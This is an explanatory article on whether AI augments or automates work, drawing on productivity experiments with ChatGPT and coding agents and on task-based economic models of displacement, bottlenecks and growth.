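# Does AI augment or automate work? Productivity studies and the signs of a sudden jump in capability

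## What augmentation, automation and a capability jump mean

Economists call it augmentation when a tool helps a person do a piece of work, and automation when the tool does the work instead. Artificial intelligence (AI) does both. Most AI systems now used in offices are large language models, programs that learn to produce text and computer code by training on vast amounts of both. Companies have built them into software for writing, customer service, law, medicine and, above all, programming.

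Augmentation and automation can both raise productivity, the amount a worker produces per hour, so productivity figures are hard to interpret. A rise may come from people working better with AI's help or from machines doing the work instead. It may also come from more people adopting a tool that has existed for a year, or from a new model that can do things no earlier model could. It is useful to be able to recognise a sudden jump of that last kind, because forecasts based on the old trend would already be out of date.

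### One fault, three tools

A programmer at an online shop learns that the checkout charges some customers twice for delivery. She has to find the cause, change the code, test the fix and release it.

With autocomplete, she finds the faulty passage herself and starts typing the correction. The tool suggests the rest of the line or function, and she accepts or ignores the suggestion. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, previewed Copilot, the best-known tool of this type, in June 2021.

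With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a programmer can paste in her code, describe the symptom and get back an explanation and a suggested fix. She still has to judge the fix, put it in the right file and run the tests.

With a coding agent, she types one instruction: "Customers are paying for delivery twice. Find out why and fix it." The agent searches the project, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. She comes back to a finished change that needs her approval. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, became generally available in May 2025.

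Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, see only one deep break in this history, between the chatbot and the agent. Autocomplete and chat suggest text, and the programmer does everything else. An agent operates the computer, while the programmer specifies the task and checks the result. The break is about who carries out the work, not how good the model is, but an agent with a poor model is of little use. In 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT had already given chat models access to files and let them run in loops, but the best model of the time resolved only 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test that gives a model a real software project and a report of a problem with it. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had passed 70% on a human-validated version of the test.

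### Tasks, jobs and where the line falls

A task is a unit of work with its own output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Fixing the delivery fault is one task in the programmer's job, which also includes planning new features, reviewing colleagues' code and explaining to the finance department why the refunds are late. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a task "a notional concept" that one can define broadly or narrowly.

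The size of the unit of work affects whether it counts as augmented or automated. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides work into small steps. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if a person does it with AI and verifies the output, and automated if the AI's output goes into the next AI step without human review. By these definitions, the agent's search for the cause is automated, and the final step is augmented because the programmer checks it. Someone who counts steps will therefore report mostly automation here, while someone who counts faults will report one augmented task.

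For a given task, augmentation means that a person still does or steers the work and AI helps them achieve more. Automation means that AI does the task and the person at most assigns it and accepts the result. Researchers draw the line between the two in three different places, so disputes remain.

**Who does the work.** This test works well with usage records. Anthropic (2025) counted full delegation as automation and back-and-forth refinement as augmentation. Where businesses had connected their own software to its Claude models, 77% of transcripts showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. In ordinary chats, the split was nearly even. By this test, the programmer moves from augmentation to automation when she switches from the chatbot to the agent.

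*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) grades tasks by how much human involvement they need. Its Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. Tasks at H1 and H2 suit automation, and tasks at H3 and above suit augmentation.

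Doing and deciding do come apart in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done. Claude made roughly 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The same session is then automation if one asks who did the work and augmentation if one asks who set its course. (A model read the transcripts and assigned each decision, and the count leaves out non-interactive use, where a person has the least occasion to steer.)

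Approval can also be a formality, because a person who approves an action without reading it has the authority to decide but hardly uses it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

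Labour economists often care most about what happens to demand for the worker. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and patents. It found that innovations that augment an occupation and innovations that automate it tend to arrive together, but that augmentation raises demand for the occupation's labour while automation lowers it.

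How a tool changes a worker's tasks does not determine whether demand for that worker rises or falls, however. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe an electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper. The electrician still does all the work and makes all the decisions, only faster. Yet if the price of installing cable falls faster than output rises, cable installers earn less. Conversely, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one task can often augment people in their other tasks and in whole jobs. If fixes become cheap, the shop may commission more software and hire a second programmer, or it may decide that one programmer can now cover two shops.

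Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless sort technologies by their likely effect on workers. Gans, an economist who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, has objected that these effects are hard to predict. He has a point about measurement, because we can see who does the work and who makes the decisions while the work is under way, but the effect on demand for workers shows up only later, in hiring and pay.

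### Time, output, quality and value

Suppose the programmer works forty hours a week, spending twenty on fixing ten faults, at two hours each, and twenty on everything else. Suppose also that her week is worth 100 units to the shop, half from the fixes and half from the rest. Then she gets an agent that cuts each fix to one hour. She keeps the same timetable, so she now fixes twenty faults a week. She was already fixing the ten worst, worth five units each, so the ten extra are minor faults such as misaligned buttons, worth one unit each.

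| | Without the agent | With the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per fix | 2 | 1 | −50% |
| Fixes per week | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Value of the fixes | 50 | 60 | +20% |
| Value of her other work | 50 | 50 | none |
| Value of the week | 100 | 110 | +10% |

The speedup, the ratio of time without AI to time with it, is 2 for fixing faults. The uplift, the factor by which AI raises her useful output across the whole job, is 1.1. If she had fixed only the ten serious faults and gone home early, she would have saved ten hours and produced exactly what she did before. These figures assume that quality stays the same. A hurried fix that broke the search page and lost the shop five units would wipe out half the gain.

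METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has worked through the arithmetic of such cases. One can measure the speedup on either the old mix of tasks or the new one. Her old week now takes thirty hours instead of forty, a gain of 33%. Her new week, with twenty fixes plus the other work, takes forty hours but would once have taken sixty, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, METR expects the gain in value to lie between those two figures. Here it is far lower, because she had run out of valuable work, so a third more time did not bring a third more value. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than its speedup suggests.

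Technical workers report larger gains from AI in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that both sets of self-reported figures are too high.

Measured output also depends on the stage of development at which it is counted. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically, analysed 28 million runs. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the number of runs rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch, the version of the code that leads to release, fell by 7%.

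Automation does not always save time. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), workers who used AI to augment their own work were 24.3% faster than workers without it, while those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower. Part of the delay came from checking and correcting the AI's output. But the workers who automated also tended to know less about the task, so the comparison does not show that automation itself slowed them down.

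### Telling cause from coincidence

That last problem is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks in a group and those outside it. For example, programmers who choose to use agents may be keener, busier or more desperate than those who don't.

A randomised experiment deals with this by choosing at random who works with AI and who works without it. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) presents to students a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Those with access took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others. Their grades were also higher by 0.41 standard deviations, a common measure of how widely results spread.

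A different sample of participants would have given a slightly different number, so researchers report a confidence interval. For the grades, the 95% interval ran from 0.23 to 0.59. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

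Even a result this clean does not settle where augmentation ends and automation begins. Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, which looks like automation, yet each of them finished the work much faster. Noy and Zhang thought it was not obvious whether this pointed to displacement or augmentation. Random assignment also covers only the people who agree to take part. METR (2026) found that developers stayed out of an experiment because they did not want to work without AI, which probably lowered its estimate of the speedup.

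In a natural experiment, an outside event rather than a coin flip determines who has access to the tool. If a regulator blocks a chatbot in one country but not in the country next door, programmers in the first country lose access regardless of their own preferences, and researchers can compare the two countries before and after the block. The comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed in just one of the countries.

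Many striking figures have neither protection. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and found that the number of programming languages a developer worked in during a month rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, in the month they first used Claude Code. The agent may have made unfamiliar languages usable, or developers may have installed it because they had just started a project in an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu call the result an association.

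### Jumps, slopes and wider use

A model's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out, whether or not anyone does. Imagine a capability score that has risen by ten points a year and stands at 120. The next model, a year later, scores 150 instead of the expected 130. If the following years bring 160 and 170, this was a level jump: one model landed far above the trend and progress then went on at the old rate. If they bring 180 and 210, the slope changed, which is to say that the rate of progress itself rose and stayed up. On the day the model with 150 comes out, nobody can tell which it is. A slope change can also happen with no remarkable model at all, if the yearly gain goes from ten points to fifteen and stays there. (Finding a score that behaves well enough to show any of this is a problem of its own.)

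Wider use of unchanged models can look like a jump in capability, or a change in its slope, in productivity data. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the share at 59%. If an agent added 10% to the value of each user's work and never improved, the average gain across all developers, including non-users, would still have risen from 3.1% to 5.9%. The break can be even sharper for a single developer, because it comes in the month they adopt the agent rather than the month a company releases a better model.

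So productivity and capability can each rise without the other. In the example of the programmer's week, if her list holds only those twenty faults, an agent ten times as fast would add nothing to the 110 units until she found another use for the hours it saved. Her meetings and her colleagues' reviews of her changes are then the bottleneck tasks, the ones that AI speeds up little and that limit the whole job. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, an overview by a technology news site, gives two more reasons why gains on tests don't appear in the accounts: people spend time checking AI output, and organisations are slow to change.

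Demirer and colleagues describe another trap, which is that steady improvement can produce an abrupt change in how people work. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to fix a fault by hand and half an hour to check an agent's fix, and she sends the agent back until the fix is right. If 45% of attempts succeed, she needs 2.2 checks on average, or 67 minutes, so fixing the fault by hand is faster. At 55% she needs 1.8 checks, or 55 minutes, so using the agent is faster. An improvement from 20% to 45% would not change how she works, but the next ten points would lead her to hand over the whole task, for a saving of five minutes.

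## What economic models predict when AI does part or all of a job

Economists mostly use task-based models to study what happens when machines take over work from people. These models treat production as a list of tasks and assign each one to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo set out the best-known version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019.

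### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

A simple example is a hypothetical firm that prepares tax returns. Each return takes ten tasks, each task costs $10 of a clerk's time, and the firm charges what it spends, $100. If software can do three of the tasks for less than the clerks cost, the firm switches to it, and each return needs 30% less clerk time. This is the displacement effect. Returns also get cheaper, so the firm sells more of them, and customers spend the money they save on other things that people make. This raises the demand for labour again, which is the productivity effect.

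How far it does so depends on how much the software costs. To keep all its clerks busy, the firm has to sell 43% more returns. If the software costs $9 a task, the price falls by 3%, to $97, and sales will hardly move. If it costs $1 a task, the price falls to $73, and a 43% rise in sales is conceivable. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For all the clerks to keep their jobs, the elasticity would have to be about 1.1 with the $1 software and almost 12 with the $9 software. Their jobs are therefore at greater risk from software that costs slightly less than they do than from software that does the same three tasks far more cheaply.

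New tasks are the model's other source of demand for labour. If the firm starts to offer advice on pensions and people are better at it than machines, clerks gain new work. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers the share of value added that goes to workers, and new tasks always raise it. They attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. They inferred these forces from industry-level data, so their estimate of how much each one contributed depends on the model being right.

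### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Real tasks differ from one another, unlike the ten in the example. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines haven't taken over. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, less qualified people can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises.

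Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Their real wages rose 39%, while their number fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost tracking and pricing and kept counting and stocking. Their real wages fell 13%, while their number rose 175%.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that where an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall.

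They acknowledge another possible reading. Their model assumes a price elasticity of demand above one, but when bookkeeping became cheaper, demand for it may not have grown enough to keep bookkeepers employed. That would explain the falling numbers but not, by itself, the rising pay, although average pay also goes up if the least skilled clerks leave first.

By this reasoning, the same AI tool can help one group of workers and hurt another. Basic coding is a chore for senior developers but the main expertise of junior ones. Automating it leaves senior developers with work that requires more expertise, and junior developers with fewer skills that employers will pay for.

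### The bottleneck formula

None of this says how much more a worker produces. For that we need the share of her working time that AI affects, *s*, and the speedup there, *g*. Take a piece of work that used to last one hour. The part that AI does not affect still lasts 1 − *s*. The affected part used to last *s* and now lasts *s*/*g*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

**total speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)**

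Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. For the programmer who spends half her week fixing bugs and now fixes them twice as fast, it gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33 times.

| Speedup of the affected work (g) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
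| 100 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |
| without limit | 2 | 10 | no ceiling |

If AI speeds up half the job, raising that speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold increases total output by less than a tenth. Even when AI speeds up nine tenths of the work tenfold (*s* = 0.9, *g* = 10), the other tenth takes up more than half of the remaining time. Someone who wants to raise output further should then focus on that tenth rather than on the model.

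### When the mix of work can change

The formula assumes that every unit of output needs the same mix of work as before. But a programmer who writes code ten times as fast might replace some deliberation with coding, building three designs and keeping the best instead of spending a week deciding which to build, as she once did.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of one input to the other rises when the first becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, and butter and margarine, where either will do. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

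With a constant σ, and a worker who divides her time as well as possible, the uplift *U* in her total output is

**U = [s · g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))**

Setting σ = 0 gives the bottleneck formula. The exponent is undefined at σ = 1, but the expression approaches *U* = *g*^*s* as σ approaches 1. This is the Cobb-Douglas version, named after economists' default production function. With *g* = 10, it gives 3.16 at *s* = 0.5 and 7.94 at *s* = 0.9, compared with 1.82 and 5.26 from the bottleneck formula.

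Much of the uplift can depend on the worker changing her timetable. Here are the results for a tenfold speedup of half the job:

| σ | Uplift with the old timetable | Uplift with the best timetable | Time then spent on the affected half | Ceiling as g grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 9% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 24% | 4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 50% | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 5.50 | 91% | none |

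In the top row, a programmer who keeps coding for twenty hours a week produces ten times as much code but no more finished products, because her other tasks take as long as before. She gains only when she cuts her coding to a few hours and spends the rest of her time on design and review. In the bottom row, she gains by coding nearly all week. A study that measures output a month after a tool arrives, before workers have changed how they divide their time, can therefore miss part of the gain.

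The ceiling also depends on σ, because it exists only if the two kinds of work are complements. Nobody knows σ well for most jobs. Time records would help estimate it, since programmers who spend far less time coding than before are behaving as if code and the rest of their work were complements. Kwa uses this reasoning to interpret a surge in code output at Anthropic. The reasoning holds only if people spend their time where it is most valuable, and some may write more code simply because it has become fun.

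### When the last human task goes

Suppose AI improves steadily, and the share of a job it can do rises from 90% to 95%, then 99%, then 100%. With *g* fixed at 10, the total speedup rises from 5.3 to 6.9, then 9.2, then 10. The speedup doesn't jump when the share goes from 99% to 100%, yet many forecasts of sudden economic change depend on that step.

Output can jump when AI does a whole job, because a firm can then produce more by running more copies of the AI without adding staff. Suppose a firm has ten analysts who each work forty hours a week, and every report needs one hour of an analyst's attention while AI does the rest. The firm can produce at most 400 reports a week, however many computers it buys. If better AI cuts the hour to half an hour, the limit rises to 800. If the next model needs no attention from an analyst, the limit disappears. Twice as many computers then produce twice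 as many reports, and hiring an eleventh analyst adds almost nothing. The last improvement in the model may be no larger than the one before it, but output now depends on computing power instead of staff.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a whole economy, assuming artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows in line with computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. If $2 of computing can replace an hour of bookkeeping, for example, no employer will pay a bookkeeper much more than $2 an hour. Labour's share of national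 income tends to zero, though wages themselves need not.

Restrepo describes where the economy ends up. How quickly it gets there depends on how fast companies can build data centres and power stations. Demand also matters, because a firm that can write unlimited reports still needs people who want to read them.

Demirer and colleagues show that a firm may also hand its last human tasks to AI before AI is better at them. Suppose a job has three steps, and a person needs ten minutes to check any piece of AI output and ten minutes to do the middle step by hand. AI succeeds at the first and last steps 95% of the time and at the middle step 80% of the time. The example ignores the AI's own time and assumes that a failed run starts again from the beginning. Considered alone, the middle step should stay with the person, because getting a good result from the AI would take her 12.5 minutes of checking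 on average. But if she does it herself, she also has to check the AI's work before and after, and the whole job takes her 31 minutes. If the AI runs all three steps and she checks only the end, the run succeeds 72% of the time and the job takes her 14 minutes on average. Giving the middle step to the AI saves her time because one check then covers all three steps.

Records of Claude use fit this prediction. Demirer and colleagues matched them with the order of steps in documented business processes and found that the steps AI carries out are next to each other far more often than chance would produce. Firms gave AI fewer of the steps it could do when those steps were scattered through a process.

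### Weak links and O-rings

Until AI can do every task in a job, automating some of them favours the workers who do the rest. The classic argument for this comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product needs *n* tasks. The quality of each task, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that remains if a given worker does that task, and the qualities are multiplied together. Ten tasks with a quality of 0.95 each leave about 60% of the value.

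If machines do nine of the ten tasks at a quality of 0.99, the product keeps 87% of its value. The last worker's quality also matters more, because one extra point from her now adds 0.91% of the full value, compared with 0.63% when everyone worked at 0.95. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) point out that a worker who hands over some tasks also has more time to improve her work on the others. In their model, labour income can therefore rise while automation is partial. They conclude that common indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers it will displace. But they also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even when the machines improve smoothly, so workers' protection can end abruptly.

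Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to economic growth. They call the tasks weak links and set σ between them below 1, so that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. By their estimate, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. Automating a task brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. If US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, total factor productivity (the output not explained by labour and capital) would have grown 87% less by 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they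 call heroic.

Their forecasts are preliminary and far apart. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Even in that case, growth does not explode until the last weak links are gone. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that faster growth requires removing "the vast majority" of them.

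Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less growth from AI than the people who build it do. The weak-link model and Restrepo's model predict the same outcome once no essential task needs a person, but they differ on how long it takes to reach that point. Jones and Tonetti base both of their automation speeds on the past, and neither speed covers AI that takes on new tasks faster than the computer industry ever did.

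Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a reason to expect full automation to take a long time. In their model, machines learn tasks from data. When tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with little data, so machines keep improving at those tasks and eventually do everything, but the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly. This result applies to machines that need data about each task or a related one, and matters less for an AI model that can work out an unfamiliar task from instructions.

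### Is augmentation better for workers?

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that workers should want AI that augments them. If a tool makes them more capable, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what it adds. The trap is that workers whom a machine can replace lose their bargaining power over wages, and then the political power they would need to get anything back. Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, managers and governments all lean towards replacing workers. In 2021, for example, the top US federal tax rate was 37% on labour income and 20% on long-term capital gains.

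Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation did far more than automation to raise median wages more than tenfold since 1820. Jones and Tonetti credit automation with most of the growth in productivity since 1950. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Brynjolfsson counts a bulldozer as augmenting its driver, while a task-based model treats it as automating the digging and leaving the driver to steer. We can't determine from two centuries of rising wages which description matters.

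Demand is the easier condition to test. Suppose AI doubles what each worker produces and the price halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, sales quadruple and the firm needs twice as many workers. If it is 1, the number of workers stays the same. If it is 0.5, sales rise by only 41% and the firm needs 29% fewer workers. Brynjolfsson's own example is airline pilots. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and people wanted to fly so much more that the number of pilots grew. The calculation is the same whether the AI helps with all of the work or takes over half of it, because each unit needs half the labour either way, so augmentation also reduces employment when demand is inelastic.

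Another condition is that the worker's skill stays scarce. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's work augments the novice but, by Autor and Thompson's logic, lowers the expert's pay. In *The Turing Transformation*, written partly as a reply to Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and colleagues argue that the distribution of gains depends more on whose tasks AI automates than on whether it automates any. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, they add that automating a rare and valuable skill can augment everyone else, while augmenting the few who have such a skill can hollow out the middle class.

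Brynjolfsson's argument is strongest on why it matters that workers are indispensable. If the elasticity of demand is 2, each halving of the labour needed per unit doubles the number of jobs, as long as the product still needs some labour. Once it needs none, the firm doesn't have to hire anyone however much its sales grow, and any worker it keeps earns no more than the cost of the computing that could replace her.

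## Randomised experiments on writing and other office work

The economic models depend on outside estimates of how much AI speeds up a task and how much of the task is left for the person. Randomised experiments measure the speedup directly, and a few also give some idea of how much work is left.

### ChatGPT and the half-hour writing task

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports a writing experiment run in January and February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and used GPT-3.5. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, managers and human resources staff. Each did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own line of work, such as writing a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use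 it. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a text editor that hardly any of them went on to use, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts without knowing which participants had access to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT saved both weak and strong writers about ten minutes. Quality rose by 18% on average, but participants with a low grade on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those with a high grade wrote no better than before. A person's first grade predicted the second fairly well without ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.41), but much less well with it (0.14).

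In their working paper of March 2023, Noy and Zhang set out what they would expect to see if people and ChatGPT were adding to each other's work. Participants would spend real time editing or prompting again, or their texts would earn higher grades than ChatGPT's raw output, which the graders also received. They found neither. Participants who edited ChatGPT's text mostly stopped within two minutes of pasting it in, and longer editing did not bring better grades. (The published version puts the share who handed in the first output unedited at 33%, the working paper at 68%. Both figures rest on what participants reported.)

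If everyone hands in text of roughly the same machine-made quality, grades converge however well each person writes alone. Automating the writing would therefore narrow the differences between workers, so the narrowing doesn't show that ChatGPT made weak writers any better at writing. Without grades for the raw output, nobody could have told whether the 18% came from people working with ChatGPT or from ChatGPT alone.

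### A task on the wrong side of the frontier

Later in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested the stronger model GPT-4 in an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The study circulated as a working paper from that September and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026).

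The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what a model can do and what it can't. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. On tasks inside the frontier, which involved inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. The weaker half of the consultants improved by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Novices also gained the most when a company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant.

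For the task outside the frontier, the consultants had to advise a company by combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. Many of them repeated the tool's mistake even though they were trained analysts and free to ignore it, which suggests that keeping a person involved does not guarantee that they will use their own judgement.

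Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked this task because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, so the 19 points measure the damage when the model fails. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how often the model fails in a consultant's normal week, which determines whether AI helps with the job as a whole. Newer models can also do much that GPT-4 could not, so the 2023 results don't show which tasks are still beyond AI at the end of 2026. People's readiness to accept a fluent wrong answer may well have changed less than the models have.

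### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can test whether AI improved people's own skills or only their output by taking the AI away and testing them again. While people work with AI, their scores reflect both their own ability and the tool's help. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, so any difference that remains when nobody has AI must come from the people themselves. If those who had AI now do better, they learned something from using it. If they do the same, the earlier gain depended on having the tool. If they do worse, they probably missed practice that the others got.

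Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, added such a test to an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to work out what had gone wrong in the business and propose a remedy. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

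Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course scored 0.55 standard deviations above the rest. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.14, and less educated people with the assistant comfortably outscored better educated people without it. The assistant saved only 1 to 1.5 minutes out of 10 or 11, so nearly all the gain was in quality. Of those who used it, 64% pasted its full text into their answer.

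Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the root of the problem to the boss, who had not yet read the email, and answer two multiple-choice questions, all without the assistant. Participants who had used AI did not do measurably worse. The less educated among them still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who had worked alone. But the gap between education groups widened again, to 0.20 standard deviations.

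Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, also found uneven gains when people used AI to learn. They had 179 students, mostly engineers, spend three days learning how language models work, using either ChatGPT alone or any resources except language models. ChatGPT raised the average exam score, but the benefit went mainly to students who were better at prompting AI and checking its answers. Students with little of this skill gained hardly anything or did worse. Together, the two studies suggest that AI narrows differences in the quality of people's work far more than differences in their knowledge.

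### Tutors and ghostwriters

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, waited longer before the final test. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about 70% of that group did. All the students then took a short test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI. They had not been told that more tests were coming, and almost none had read up on the topic.

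On the first test, students without access to AI got 56% of the answers right, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. After a week the lead was 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. The first result also has a weakness, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during the test. Leaving them out roughly halves the effect, from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. No one broke the rules in the second session.

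Contractor and Reyes also read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the users by how they used AI. 61% worked with it, typically by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. The table compares each group with people who had no AI, in standard deviations. The figures for students are for essay grades.

| Group | Work done with AI available | Later work without AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
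| Argentina, less educated | +1.24 | +0.17 | none |
| Argentina, better educated | +0.83 | +0.07 | none |
| Students who used AI as a tutor | +0.09 | +0.23 | one week |
| Students who did both | +0.89 | +0.25 | one week |
| Students who had AI write for them | +1.50 | −0.14 | one week |

The students who wrote the best essays in the first session had no advantage a week later. Those who used AI as a tutor wrote ordinary essays at first, but their lead on the knowledge tests mostly lasted, falling from 0.34 to 0.24.

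Only the two Argentine rows compare randomly assigned groups. The students chose how to use AI, and those who had it write for them may have cared less about the topic from the start. They were also only about seven people, or 9% of the users. The Argentine experiment shows a similar pattern, but that comparison isn't randomised either. Among participants who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who spent more than the median time did far better on the follow-up than those who spent less, though the two groups' assisted answers had been equally good. Diligent people would probably spend more time and do better on the follow-up with or without AI.

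Experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, for instance by giving them a version of the chatbot that withheld answers. Later test scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations in four of the experiments and did not rise measurably in the other two. The way people use AI therefore seems to affect how much they retain, though the size of the effect varies widely.

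### What an unaided test leaves out

One objection to a follow-up test without the tool is that workers will still have it in their later work. An electrician who loses his electric cable stripper is no faster than he was before he owned it, but he did all of the work while he had it. The test would find no lasting gain, but it would be wrong to conclude that the machine had replaced him. Conversely, a person who lets AI write the whole answer and then reads it attentively may do well on questions about it afterwards.

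An unaided test therefore measures whether people learned something, which overlaps with augmentation but isn't the same. Learning may not matter at all to a manager who only needs the report by Friday. It matters more when someone has to notice that the tool is wrong, as the consultants in 2023 often failed to do, or when a firm relies on its junior staff to become experts. An experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite is discouraging on that last point. A drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

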